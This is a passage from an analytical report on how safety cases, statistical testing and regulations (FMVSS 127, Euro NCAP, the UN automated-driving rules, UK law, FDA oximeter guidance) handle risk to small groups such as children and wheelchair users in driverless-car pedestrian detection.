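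Exclusions and emergency stops can also move risk elsewhere. Cars that avoid one school may drive past another. In a paper on the vocabulary of vehicle safety standards, Koopman and Widen (2024) describe reports of robotaxis in San Francisco that interfered with emergency responders. A car that stops because it cannot handle a situation safely can block a fire engine. Pedestrian detection tests do not measure the risk to people who then wait longer for help.

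### Applying ALARP to one group

To apply ALARP to children, the developer asks of each measure whether its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in their risk. Suppose the measure is to drive at 30 km/h instead of 50 km/h on a 400-metre stretch outside each school. This adds 19 seconds to a trip. If the fleet passes schools 10 million times a year while the lower speed applies, the delay adds up to about 53,000 hours, which costs £1.1 million at £20 an hour. If the lower speed prevents one child's death a year, and the developer values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit exceeds the cost. The developer would have to adopt the measure even without the extra weight that ALARP gives to safety. (All the values are invented.)

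Under ALARP, preventing a child's death counts as much as preventing any other death, even when children are so few that missing them barely changes the average miss rate. But a developer who sees a good average may never look for measures that would help children.

ALARP has a more serious weakness for very small groups, because a measure that protects fewer people has a smaller total benefit to weigh against its cost. Suppose the city's 20,000 wheelchair users face a yearly risk of death of 21 in a million from the fleet, and new training images would halve it at a cost of £1 million a year. The measure would prevent 0.21 deaths a year, worth £420,000, so it would cost 2.4 times its benefit. ALARP would require it if the developer sets the threshold for gross disproportion at three times the benefit, but not at twice the benefit. The same reduction in risk for 400,000 children would be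 worth £8.4 million, so at the same cost the measure would be required under either threshold.

The result therefore depends on both the group's size and the danger each member faces. A fixed limit on group risk compensates for this because it applies however small the group is.

The result also depends on what the calculation includes. If the developer uses the same detector in ten similar cities, the benefit of the wheelchair images is ten times as large, while the cost of collecting them hardly changes. The benefit would then be £4.2 million against a cost of £1 million, so the measure would be required under either threshold. Menon and Alexander make a similar point about a measure that reduces several hazards at once. Its cost may look unreasonable when weighed against any one hazard but reasonable when weighed against all of them. For instance, better detection of partly hidden people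 would help children, wheelchair users and adults behind parked cars.

Menon and Alexander also note that several designs can each make overall risk as low as reasonably practicable but distribute it differently. One might protect passengers better and another pedestrians. A general ALARP claim gives no reason to choose between them, so the developer's preference can go unrecorded. An ALARP claim for each group would require the developer to explain why a design safer for children was not reasonably practicable. If the reason is that it would shift risk to another group, the safety case should identify that group and show that its risk stays within the limit set for it.

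### Does fairness belong in a safety case?

Some engineers would prefer to keep fairness out of safety cases. They can measure how often a car hits children, but they have no special authority to decide how a city should share risk between children and adults. A safety case that covers both questions could become longer and vaguer, and a safety reviewer may not be qualified to judge the fairness argument.

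The guidance by Hawkins and colleagues leaves out legal and ethical considerations and takes the resulting acceptance criteria as an input. This division of work is sensible, but it only works if someone supplies criteria that mention groups. If the input is a single limit on total deaths, the engineers can follow every step correctly and approve Fleet A. Hawkins and colleagues write that any definition of "sufficiently safe" must take account of ethical issues.

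Porter and colleagues reject a sharp boundary between safety and ethics because they regard safety as part of ethics, with avoiding harm as one ethical concern among others. On this view, an engineer who accepts a limit on average risk makes an ethical choice, because that limit permits some distributions of harm and forbids others.

Group risks kept in a separate document can also be lost or go out of date. Menon and Alexander warn that this can happen to ethical information if nothing links it to the safety case. A software update might trigger new safety tests while the fairness document is still based on last year's detector.

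The objection is stronger against claims of equality. Suppose an update halves adults' risk and leaves children's unchanged. Nobody is worse off, but the gap between the groups may widen, and a claim that the gap is small could become false. If that claim were a condition of safety, the developer might have to withhold an update that would save lives. A limit on each group's risk avoids this problem, because the update would not change children's risk.

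Injuries to a group belong in the safety case, with limits that a regulator or another public body has set or at least approved. Issues such as privacy, fares and whether a wheelchair user can get into a taxi can go in a separate ethics argument like PRAISE. Some problems belong in both. If a car makes Black pedestrians wait longer to cross, the delay is unfair even if nobody is hurt, and it also becomes a safety issue if people lose patience and step into traffic.

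## How much data does a claim about a small group need?

A developer who sets a limit on the risk to children needs enough encounters with children to test whether the risk is below that limit. The number of encounters depends on how low the limit is, how many groups the developer tests and how confident the developer must be in the result.

### Tests without a miss

A detector that encounters n children and misses none could still have a true miss rate above zero. If that rate were p, the chance of no misses in n independent encounters would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For a miss rate of 1%, this chance first drops below 5% at 299 encounters. After 299 such encounters without a miss, a developer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. This 1% is an upper confidence bound, which is roughly 3/n when there are no misses.

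A single miss raises the required number to 473, and two misses raise it to 628. The developer has to decide how many misses to allow before testing starts, because adding encounters until the result looks good would invalidate the 95% confidence level. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5% is well within the limit, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 encounters without a miss. It would be more likely to pass a larger test that allows a few misses.

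The encounters also have to be independent, so 299 video frames of one child in one coat are closer to one encounter than to 299.

Limits on dangerous failures are much lower than 1%. In the worked example of children at crossings, the car may detect a child late at most once in 3 million crossings. Directly supporting a claim that it meets this limit would take about 9 million crossings without a late detection. About 24,000 children make that many crossings in a year, at 380 each.

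### Twenty groups at once

If a developer tests 20 groups, some may pass by luck. Suppose the true miss rate is exactly 1% for every group. Each group then has a 5% chance of getting through 299 encounters without a miss, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of groups. Each group's chance of passing by luck can then be at most 0.25%, which requires 597 encounters per group without a miss, or 11,940 for all 20 groups.

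The developer needs the correction to rely on each group's result separately, but not to make a single launch decision that requires all 20 groups to pass. In that case, a group with too high a miss rate would still have to pass its own test by luck for the launch to go ahead.

Searching for gaps produces false alarms in the same way. Li and colleagues tested eight detectors for overall gaps on three traits, making 24 comparisons, each with a 5% significance threshold. After a Bonferroni correction, all eight age gaps remain significant, but of the three skin-tone gaps that were significant before the correction, only RetinaNet's still is.

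### What 71 children can show

All of Li and colleagues' night-time miss rates for children are multiples of 1/71, which implies 71 labelled children. Cascade R-CNN missed 24 of them, or 33.8%. The 95% confidence interval, a range of true miss rates reasonably compatible with this result, is roughly 24% to 45%. The detector missed 6.8% of adults at night, so the gap is real, but it could be from about 17 to 39 percentage points.

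Adding more adults would hardly narrow that range. Li and colleagues repeated their overall age comparison with all 591 children and as few as 20% of the adults, and Cascade R-CNN's gap stayed between 21.3 and 21.6 points. Removing four-fifths of the adults raises the gap's standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, only from about 1.82 to 1.85 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the children.

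*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) points out that guidance on sample sizes for these audits has often ignored groups of unequal size. For a detector with Cascade R-CNN's miss rates, the most informative sample of a given size would contain about two children for every adult, but Li and colleagues' images contained 33 adults for every child.

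Even a large gap in miss rates can go undetected in a very small group. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how extreme a group's result must be before a test can detect a disadvantage. For a detector that misses 5% of pedestrians, a simple binomial version of this calculation requires 3 misses in a group of 10, 10 in a group of 100 and 63 in a group of 1,000. A true miss rate of 10%, twice the average, would usually go undetected in the group of 10.

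Medical audits have the same problem. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of models that predict clinical risk, estimated that it needed about 8,000 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 5 percentage points. In its simulation, 8,000 patients gave a 73% chance and 12,000 gave 88%. None of its 78 subgroups had as many as 8,000 patients. The median subgroup had 308, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

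Pedestrian tests need fewer people to detect a gap of that size, partly because every labelled pedestrian counts towards the miss rate. In *KAISEN*, only patients who had the predicted outcome count towards the equivalent figure. Testing about 430 children and 430 adults would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a miss rate of 10% from one of 5%.

### When no significant gap is found

In dry weather, PRNet missed 53.6% of children and 33.2% of adults, a statistically significant gap of 20.4 points. In rain, it missed 75.0% of children and 53.3% of adults. This gap of 21.7 points is larger but not significant, because the number of children fell from 433 to about 20. Li and colleagues saw that three detectors' gaps were no longer significant in rain and suggested that rain may reduce bias marginally, but PRNet's figures don't support even a marginal reduction.

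A test meant to show that a detector misses two groups equally often has to start by assuming a difference. A non-inferiority test assumes that the detector misses one group more often than the other by at least a stated margin, and the data must rule this out. An equivalence test does this in both directions. In practice, the developer calculates a confidence interval for the gap in miss rates and checks whether it stays within the margin.

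Li and colleagues' night images contained 119 darker-skinned and 411 lighter-skinned people. Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points. For these two detectors, the results would be:

| Detector | Darker-skinned missed | Lighter-skinned missed | 95% interval for the gap (darker minus lighter) | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 3.4% | 7.3% | −7.5 to +1.5 points | Yes |
| ALFNet | 73.9% | 73.5% | −8.5 to +9.4 points | Not shown |

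ALFNet's observed gap is half a point, but given the data, the true gap could be 9 points against darker-skinned people. Cascade R-CNN passes the non-inferiority test but would fail an equivalence test, because it may miss lighter-skinned people considerably more often than darker-skinned people.

The number of people a test needs depends on the margin, which is the gap in miss rates the test is meant to rule out. If a detector's true miss rate were 5% in both groups, a developer would need about 235 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point gap, and about 5,900 in each for the same chance of ruling out a 1-point gap. The developer should choose the margin before testing and base it on harm, for instance on the largest gap that would keep children's risk within the limit set for them.

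*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) offers methods for auditing many overlapping groups. One method flags a group when the evidence shows that its error exceeds a target by more than 5 percentage points. This is useful for finding problems, but a tiny group rarely has enough data to be flagged. So for a safety claim, the upper bound on each group's disparity is more useful than the absence of a flag.

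Very large samples cause the opposite problem, because even a tiny gap can be statistically significant. With 194,909 pedestrians split evenly into two groups and a miss rate of about 6%, a gap of 0.2 percentage points would be enough. Khoshkdahan and colleagues therefore also report Cohen's h, which measures the size of a gap regardless of the number of people, and treat values of 0.6 or more as high. In Li and colleagues' tests, Cascade R-CNN's overall age gap has a Cohen's h of 0.63.

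### How many miles?

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to prove that they were safer than human drivers. Based on a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they would have to drive at least 275 million miles without a death. Waymo's cars have now driven almost that far. Proving the same for child pedestrians would take much more driving, because their deaths are rarer. Human drivers in the United States killed 172 pedestrians aged 14 or under in 2024, according to NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2026), and Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year. At that rate, automated cars would have to drive 52 billion miles without killing a child pedestrian.

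Injuries are more common, so they need fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock's formula for showing that a fleet's rate is lower than the human rate is:

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

Here n is the number of miles, H is the human rate per mile and λ is the fleet's true rate. The two constants correspond to 95% confidence and an 80% chance of reaching that confidence. If the fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, it must drive enough miles that human drivers would have had about 124 of the crashes in question over the same distance.

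Waymo estimated that human drivers would have had 93 pedestrian injury crashes over the 271.3 million miles its cars drove. Children aged 14 or under were 9.2% of the pedestrians injured nationally in 2024, which suggests that 8.6 of those crashes would have involved children. No comparable injury figure exists for people with mobility aids, but 123 of them died in crashes that year, compared with 7,080 pedestrians. If the same ratio held for injuries, they would account for about 1.6 crashes.

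| Group | Expected crashes with human drivers over 271.3 million miles | Miles needed if the fleet is 50% safer | Miles needed if it is 20% safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pedestrians | 93 | 57 million | 361 million |
| Children | 8.6 | 610 million | 3.9 billion |
| People with mobility aids | 1.6 | 3.3 billion | 21 billion |

(Kalra and Paddock's approximation is unreliable for small numbers of crashes, so the column for a fleet that is 50% safer uses exact Poisson probabilities instead.)

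Showing that a fleet was 20% safer than human drivers for children would require 14 times the distance Waymo's fleet has driven, and showing the same for people with mobility aids would require 77 times that distance. These figures are optimistic because they treat the human rate as known. Kalra and Paddock point out that the human rate is an estimate, that many crashes go unreported and that human driving changes over time. The American traffic death rate per mile, for example, fell by 37% between 1994 and 2013.

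Larger improvements take less data to detect. If at most three of Waymo's seven pedestrian injury crashes involved children, the reduction for children would already be statistically significant. For people with mobility aids, even zero crashes would be weak evidence of a reduction, because a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 20% chance of the same result.

Kalra and Paddock start from miles alone and assume no other knowledge about the car. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, describes work on how much driving adds to the confidence a developer already had. Suppose that before launch, a developer sees a 10% chance that its cars injure people with mobility aids as often as human drivers do, and a 90% chance that they do so a tenth as often. After 271.3 million miles without such an injury, the first possibility falls to 2.5%. If it had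 started at 50%, it would still be 19%. Most of the confidence about a small group therefore has to come from evidence collected before the cars enter service.

### How often does each group meet a car?

Crashes per mile driven don't show how dangerous an encounter with a child is, because a fleet may meet few or many children. Pedestrian counts usually cover only certain places and times, as Linehan, Nelson and Cohen (2026) explain in *Improving the Denominator of Safety Rankings for Bicyclist and Pedestrian Safety*. They estimated how much people walk in 15 Californian cities by combining a 2017 travel survey with census data.

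The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison between groups. NHTSA's figures give about 14 pedestrian injuries a year per 100,000 children aged 5 to 14, and 25 per 100,000 adults aged 30 to 49. Linehan and colleagues estimate that, in central cities, children in this age group walk about 47% as far as the adults, which would make their risk per mile 21% higher than the adults'. In the suburbs they walk about 79% as far, which would make it 29% lower.

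Even miles walked are a crude measure, since walking through a park involves no cars. *Gender and age differences in components of traffic-related pedestrian death rates* argues that exposure should include only time spent crossing or walking along roads. It uses quasi-induced exposure, which treats people who were not at fault in their crashes as a rough sample of everyone on the road. The method is harder to apply to children, because police may blame a child who ran out even if the driver was speeding.

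Crashes involving wheelchair users are hard to count. NHTSA's definition of a pedestrian excludes people in wheelchairs, and the agency has recorded the type of device in fatal crashes only since 2022. BMJ's *US pedestrian wheelchair users third more likely to die in car crashes* (2015) describes how Kraemer and Benton had to estimate wheelchair users' deaths from police data and newspaper stories. They used capture-recapture, which estimates a total from the overlap between two incomplete lists. If one list has 100 deaths, the other has 80 and 40 appear on both, the estimated total is 100 × 80 / 40 = 200, provided the lists are independent. Kraemer and Benton estimated about 528 deaths over seven years.

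Another approach compares the mix of crashes, which needs no denominators. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) uses it to compare the types of crash that driverless cars and human drivers have. Applied to age, it would test whether children make up more than the usual 9.2% of injured pedestrians. Three children among Waymo's seven pedestrian crashes would be a significant excess, since a share that high would occur by chance about 2% of the time. But three crashes would still be 65% fewer than the 8.6 expected with human drivers, so the mix can show that a group benefits less than others but not that its risk has risen.

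An operator could count encounters from its own recordings, but any children its detector misses would also be missing from the count. The operator would need people, or a much better offline detector, to check a sample of the video.

### Who belongs to the group?

Labels taken from images record how a person looks to an annotator, which may differ from how that person identifies. Two annotators judging race or ethnicity in 648 images for Girrbach and colleagues agreed with a kappa of only 0.65, compared with 0.83 to 0.93 for age in Li and colleagues' images. Appearance is often the relevant trait for a detector, because a camera responds to reflected light. Self-reported identity matters more for claims about discrimination and for invisible disabilities.

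Labelling mistakes increase the amount of data needed. Suppose 15% of the people labelled darker-skinned are really lighter-skinned, and 5% of those labelled lighter-skinned are really darker-skinned. If the mistakes are unrelated to detection, the measured gap in detection rates will be only 80% of the true one, and a test will need about 56% more people to find it.

Finer categories leave fewer people in each group. The 789 darker-skinned people in BDD100K would average 263 per type if divided among three Fitzpatrick types, and fewer per shade on the newer ten-shade Monk scale. Combining traits can make groups smaller still. Of the 71 children in Li and colleagues' night images, 68 appear in EuroCity Persons, which has no skin-tone labels, so at most three children could be included in a night-time comparison by skin tone.

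Rarity can also stop researchers from labelling a group. Li and colleagues did not label skin tone in the European images because they found so few darker-skinned people there. They used only two genders and two age groups, so their results cannot show whether detectors miss elderly people more often than other adults. Girrbach and colleagues excluded distant people when they discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels became unreliable below that size. A pedestrian 69 pixels tall would usually be too narrow to keep.

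Better labels can conflict with privacy. Girrbach and colleagues release their race and gender labels only on request, and users must acknowledge the ethical concerns. Volunteers can consent and describe themselves, unlike passers-by in a street video, but volunteers may not move or dress like the people a car will meet. Publishing details of a small number of cases can also identify people. If Waymo stated which of its seven pedestrian crashes involved a wheelchair user, neighbours might recognise the person. Stating only how many of the seven did would reveal less and still be useful.

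### Simulation, staged tests and synthetic images

A simulator can produce thousands of encounters with wheelchair users in a day. It can also replace an adult with a child in an otherwise identical scene. Comparing such pairs is efficient because only the scenes where the outcomes differ matter. Suppose the detector misses the child but finds the adult in eight scenes, and the reverse never happens. If the detector were equally good at finding both, a result this one-sided, in either direction, would occur by chance 0.8% of the time. However, this shows a gap only in the simulator.

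Results from X-World, the simulated dataset with wheelchairs and canes, suggest that simulated images are more reliable for ranking groups by detection score than for estimating the scores themselves. Mask R-CNN, trained on MS COCO, scored highest for cane users and lowest for wheelchair users in both simulated and real images. But its score for wheelchair users was about two and a half times as high in real images as in simulated ones, so the simulated score would have been a poor estimate of real performance. The real images came from the web, so they don't show how well the results transfer to a car's camera.

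Li and colleagues decided against generating images of different light and weather because such images can look unnatural. For example, a fog filter over a clear photograph leaves out some of the ways fog changes a real scene. An advantage of synthetic fog, though, is that annotators can label a person's age before the fog hides it.

Staged tests avoid some of these problems because they use real sensors and brakes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system demonstrated only 6 of 14 driving skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The tests also revealed previously unknown unsafe situations. A short test programme can expose a bad system,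 but confirming a very low crash rate is harder because the result then depends on how closely the test scenes match real streets. A hundred runs with the same child-sized dummy also provide little evidence about how a system would respond to children who wear different clothes or move differently.

Kalra and Paddock expected some uncertainty to remain whatever methods developers used, and suggested pilot studies before widespread use. A pilot near a school would produce encounters with children much faster than ordinary driving would, but it would expose those children to a system whose risk to them is still uncertain. The developer could begin at low speeds with a trained driver at the wheel, and count how often the software detects a child later than the driver does.

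## What do vehicle and medical device rules require for each group?

None of the main vehicle rules sets a numerical limit on how much risk may differ between groups of pedestrians. The closest is an American braking test that includes a child-sized mannequin. Medical device regulation has gone further. Pulse oximeters estimate blood oxygen, and in January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a numerical limit on how much their accuracy may differ between skin tones.

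| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Treatment of groups |
|---|---|---|
| US emergency braking standard | Adopted, but compliance not due before September 2029 | Pass/fail tests, one of them with a child mannequin |
| Euro NCAP ratings | In use, voluntary | Points for tests, including a child test |
| UN regulation on automated driving | Not yet in force | General duty, argued in a safety case |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed, full system planned for 2027 | Aggregate test and a comparison with careful drivers |
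| European expert group's recommendations (2020) | Advice only | No category of road user worse off |
| FDA guidance on pulse oximeters | Issued as a draft in January 2025 | Numerical limit on the difference between groups |

### The American braking standard

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) requires new cars and light trucks to have automatic emergency braking, which must brake for a vehicle or pedestrian ahead if the driver fails to. The 2024 rule, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, specifies two pedestrian mannequins, one the size of an average man and one the size of a six- or seven-year-old child. Their legs move when they cross or walk along the road.

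| Mannequin | Speed of car (km/h) | Lighting |
|---|---|---|
| Adult walking from the right, in line with the edge of the car | 10–60 | Daylight |
| Adult walking from the right, in line with the middle of the car | 10–60 | Daylight, low beams, high beams |
| Adult running from the left | 10–60 | Daylight |
| Child crossing from the right between parked cars and the car's path | 10–50 | Daylight |
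| Adult standing in the road | 10–55 | Daylight, low beams, high beams |
| Adult walking along the road, away from the car | 10–65 | Daylight, low beams, high beams |

The car must not touch the mannequin at any speed in the test range. Several manufacturers wanted NHTSA to allow low-speed impacts, but the agency refused. It also doesn't allow repeat attempts after a failure.

The child mannequin appears in only one of the 12 combinations of movement and lighting. Suppose a car hits the mannequin, adult or child, in a fifth of runs, and NHTSA runs each combination once. If the runs are independent, the car has a 9% chance of passing all 11 adult tests but an 80% chance of passing the only child test. So the standard is much more likely to expose an unreliable response to adults than one to children.

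The child test is nevertheless demanding, because two parked vehicles hide the mannequin until late. For a car 1.8 metres wide, the mannequin walks 1.9 metres from the edge of the parked vehicles to the middle of the car's path. This takes 1.4 seconds at 5 km/h, and a car at 50 km/h travels 19 metres in that time. If the car can stop from 60 km/h in 17 metres, it needs about 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h. That leaves about half a second to detect the mannequin and start braking, and ten missed frames at 30 frames a second would use up two-thirds of it.

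NHTSA tried the test on six production cars from model years 2023 and 2024. Three avoided the child at speeds up to 50 km/h and the other three only up to 40 km/h, where the car has about 0.7 seconds to react. In the matching daylight test, all six avoided an unobstructed adult, who also walked from the right to the middle of the car's path, at up to 60 km/h. These results are useful because they come from complete vehicles, unlike the miss rates of research detectors. However, they don't show that the cars were worse at recognising children, since only the child was obstructed. To separate the effects of age and obstruction, NHTSA would have to test both mannequins with and without the obstruction.

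### What NHTSA told the commenters

In comments on the proposed standard, many members of the public named children, people with dark skin and people who use wheelchairs or other mobility devices as particularly vulnerable. Several organisations, including Consumer Reports and AARP, which represents older Americans, wanted more tests with the child mannequin and tests with a new mannequin representing a woman. NHTSA replied that it lacked the research to expand the use of the child mannequin and knew of no standard for a mannequin representing a small woman. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had commented that the evidence did not show that current systems were tuned only to the adult male mannequin.

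NHTSA left out a night test of a child running out from behind parked cars because that situation is very rare, and it considered such a test neither practical nor reasonable. This doesn't explain why the night tests with an adult standing in the road or walking along it have no child version. The research detectors that Li and colleagues tested missed 63% of children at night, so a night test with a child would be among the most informative.

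NHTSA responded more favourably on skin tone, agreeing with commenters that sensors should detect people of all skin tones. The international standard for pedestrian mannequins doesn't specify skin colour, so the agency borrowed the cyclist mannequin standard's range, which runs from very dark to very light. But it doesn't require matched tests at the two ends of the range, and the mannequin's long-sleeved black shirt and blue trousers leave little skin visible. NHTSA also pointed out that the commenters had provided no data showing that existing systems failed to detect a wide range of skin tones.

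This puts the burden of proof on the public. Manufacturers own the systems and could run the tests cheaply, but most commenters could not. Results from research detectors give little reason to expect a large gap, so the omission may do no harm, but testing with two mannequins of different colours would provide better evidence than an absence of complaints.

The standard contains no test for people with mobility aids. The American Foundation for the Blind asked for more inclusive mannequins, and other commenters suggested ones with wheelchairs, walkers, scooters or canes. NHTSA said that such mannequins needed more development, research and testing, and that it would follow their progress and might include them later.

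AARP also asked whether testing at a walking speed of 5 km/h was slow enough to protect people who walk more slowly. NHTSA answered that slower pedestrians are easier to avoid because the car has more time to identify them, and that it expected manufacturers not to switch off braking for them. The stationary test partly supports that expectation, but it doesn't cover someone who moves in an unusual way, such as a wheelchair user who travels backwards.

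### The changing deadline

No manufacturer has to comply with FMVSS 127 yet. The original deadline was 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. In November 2024, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) corrected an error in the obstructed-pedestrian test, which uses the child mannequin.

Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) report in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, asked a federal appeals court in January 2025 to review the standard. The court put the case on hold the next month at the Department of Transportation's request. In March 2026, the department told the court that it was preparing to propose giving manufacturers two more years to comply.

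On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline to 1 September 2031 for large manufacturers and 2032 for small ones. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announces a proposed rule, not a final one, so the 2029 deadline still stands for now. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal appears in the Federal Register.

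NHTSA's reason is that model year 2025 vehicles had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. A delay would lead to more deaths if the systems work as NHTSA predicted in 2024, when it estimated that the standard would prevent at least 362 deaths and 24,321 injuries a year. The agency justified the standard with these totals and did not set a target for any group of pedestrians.

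### Euro NCAP's child test

Euro NCAP, a European programme that gives new cars star ratings, also tests whether a car brakes for a child who comes out from behind parked vehicles. Under its recent protocols, the car has travelled at up to 60 km/h in this test, 10 km/h above the American maximum. NHTSA notes that Euro NCAP's pedestrian tests are similar to its own and that many cars earn full marks.

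Euro NCAP is not a regulator, so a car with a poor result can still go on sale. Its star rating combines points from many tests, so good results elsewhere can make up for a weak response to the child-sized mannequin, and a buyer who sees only the stars would not know. The separate child test score is more useful for a safety case, although it covers one mannequin in a few prescribed situations.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

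A braking test can specify a mannequin and a speed because the system performs one narrow task. A driverless car has to handle situations that nobody has listed, so the new UN regulation relies mainly on a safety case. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that, at a meeting in March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the regulation depends more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

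The manufacturer's safety management system must cover the whole life of the automated driving system, and auditors must check it, according to UN News (2026). Simulators and other test environments must also meet credibility criteria. This matters for small groups, since much of the evidence about wheelchair users is likely to come from simulation. Once the cars are in use, the manufacturer must report critical and significant occurrences, and each vehicle needs equipment that records safety-relevant data. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes these last two duties as part of the global technical regulation, a parallel document for countries with a different vehicle certification system.

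The overall standard in that document is freedom from unreasonable risk and safety at least as good as a competent and careful human driver's. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, contrasts the safety-case approach with a single, bright-line performance metric. Without such a metric, a developer can't satisfy the regulation just by reporting a good average, but it also has no fixed target that requires it to report children's risk separately. An approval authority that wants results by age will have to ask for them when it assesses whether the remaining risk is reasonable.

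The UN vehicle forum voted for the regulation in June, but it is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the countries in the underlying agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027. It won't bind countries that object or give notice that they don't intend to apply it on that date.

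Individual countries can also add requirements. China's representative told the drafting body in January that China's national regulation adds further, more detailed provisions to the UN's global draft, and the American representative said the United States would publish the draft for public comment. Either step could introduce tests for particular groups without changing the UN draft.

Monitoring could make the biggest difference at the least cost. If manufacturers recorded each injured pedestrian's approximate age and whether the person used a mobility aid, authorities could combine reports from all fleets. A company can learn little from two injuries to wheelchair users, but combining reports from 20 companies with similar numbers would provide about 40 cases to examine.

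### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a Statement of Safety Principles, which officials will use to decide whether a vehicle may drive itself and to monitor it afterwards. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain are safer with the vehicles than without them.

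The second aim is an aggregate test, so Fleet A in the invented city would meet it by cutting total deaths from 88 to 48 a year, even though it doubles the number of children killed. The first aim gives children more protection, because a careful driver slows down near a school and watches for feet under parked cars. An official could reasonably conclude that a fleet that killed twice as many children did not drive that carefully. But the Act doesn't state whether a vehicle must match a careful driver for every group or only on average, so a developer could dispute that conclusion.

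The Statement of Safety Principles could settle the matter. The Department for Transport opened a call for evidence on it in June 2025 and asked for views on fairness between road users, among other subjects. A principle that vehicles should treat road users fairly would add another general duty, whereas one that no group should face more risk than it does from careful and competent drivers would set a test for each group. Applying that test would still require an estimate of, for example, how often such drivers hit children.

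The Equality Act 2010 also requires British public authorities to have due regard to equality when they carry out their functions. The protected characteristics include age, disability and race. Ministers must therefore consider who might lose from the principles they write. The duty doesn't set a limit on risk, and an authority can have due regard to a disadvantage and still accept it.

### Europe's recommendations on unequal risk

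In 2020, an expert group advising the European Commission recommended that no category of road user should face more risk than with conventional driving. This is closer to a test for each group than anything in these laws. But the group's example categories are ways of travelling, such as walking, cycling and riding a motorcycle. Developers who use only those categories could miss a rise in deaths among children on foot.

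On existing inequalities, the group added that vehicles should adapt to vulnerable people instead of expecting those people to adapt to new dangers.

These recommendations are not binding and contain no numerical limits. Like Germany's ethics code, they are most useful to a regulator deciding what "unreasonable risk" means.

### A numerical limit for pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines red and infrared light through it. Blood absorbs the two kinds of light in proportions that depend on how much oxygen it carries, so the device can estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen. Melanin in the skin also absorbs light, and many oximeters read too high on darker skin.

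A pulse oximeter reading that is too high can hide a dangerous lack of oxygen. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared oximeter readings with arterial blood measurements in American hospital patients. When the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, the true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients.

FDA's 2013 guidance made such a gap easy to miss. It recommended testing an oximeter on at least ten healthy people, of whom at least two, or 15% if that was more, should have dark skin. The main measure of accuracy was the root-mean-square error over all readings, which for a finger clip should be no more than 3 percentage points. Suppose the readings are off by 1 point for eight lighter-skinned people and by 4 points for two darker-skinned people, with the same number of readings from each. The overall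 error is:

√((8 × 1² + 2 × 4²) / 10) = 2 points

The oximeter would pass by a wide margin. For the same reason, a detector that misses a quarter of children can pass a limit on the overall miss rate.

The January 2025 draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, recommends a much larger study of at least 150 participants, with at least a quarter from each of three bands of the ten-shade Monk Skin Tone scale. The darkest band would therefore contain at least 38 people instead of two.

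Researchers would assess skin tone in two ways. They would compare each person's skin with the Monk shades by eye, and they would use an instrument to measure the individual typology angle (ITA), which is calculated from the skin's lightness (L*) and its position on a scale from blue to yellow (b*):

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

When b* is 15, a skin lightness of 70 gives an angle of 53 degrees and a lightness of 30 gives −53 degrees. The instrument removes much of the disagreement between observers that affects skin-tone labels in street images.

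The draft limits the difference in bias between groups, where bias is the average amount by which the oximeter reads too high or too low. The difference should be no more than 1.5 percentage points when true saturation is above 85%, and no more than 3.5 points when it is between 70% and 85%. If an oximeter reads 0.5 points too high on the lightest skin and 2.5 points too high on the darkest, the difference is 2 points, which exceeds the limit for the upper range but not for the lower one.

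A limit on overall error applies as well, which guards against levelling down.

The draft guidance does not replace the 2013 guidance until the FDA finalises it. Even then, its numbers would not be binding, so a manufacturer could try to persuade the agency with other evidence.

### Writing a limit for pedestrian detection

Oximeter tests are easier to design than tests of a driverless car. Each participant provides many readings that researchers can check against blood samples, so even a small average difference shows up among 150 people. A late detection of a pedestrian is a rare yes-or-no event, so measuring how often it happens takes millions of encounters.

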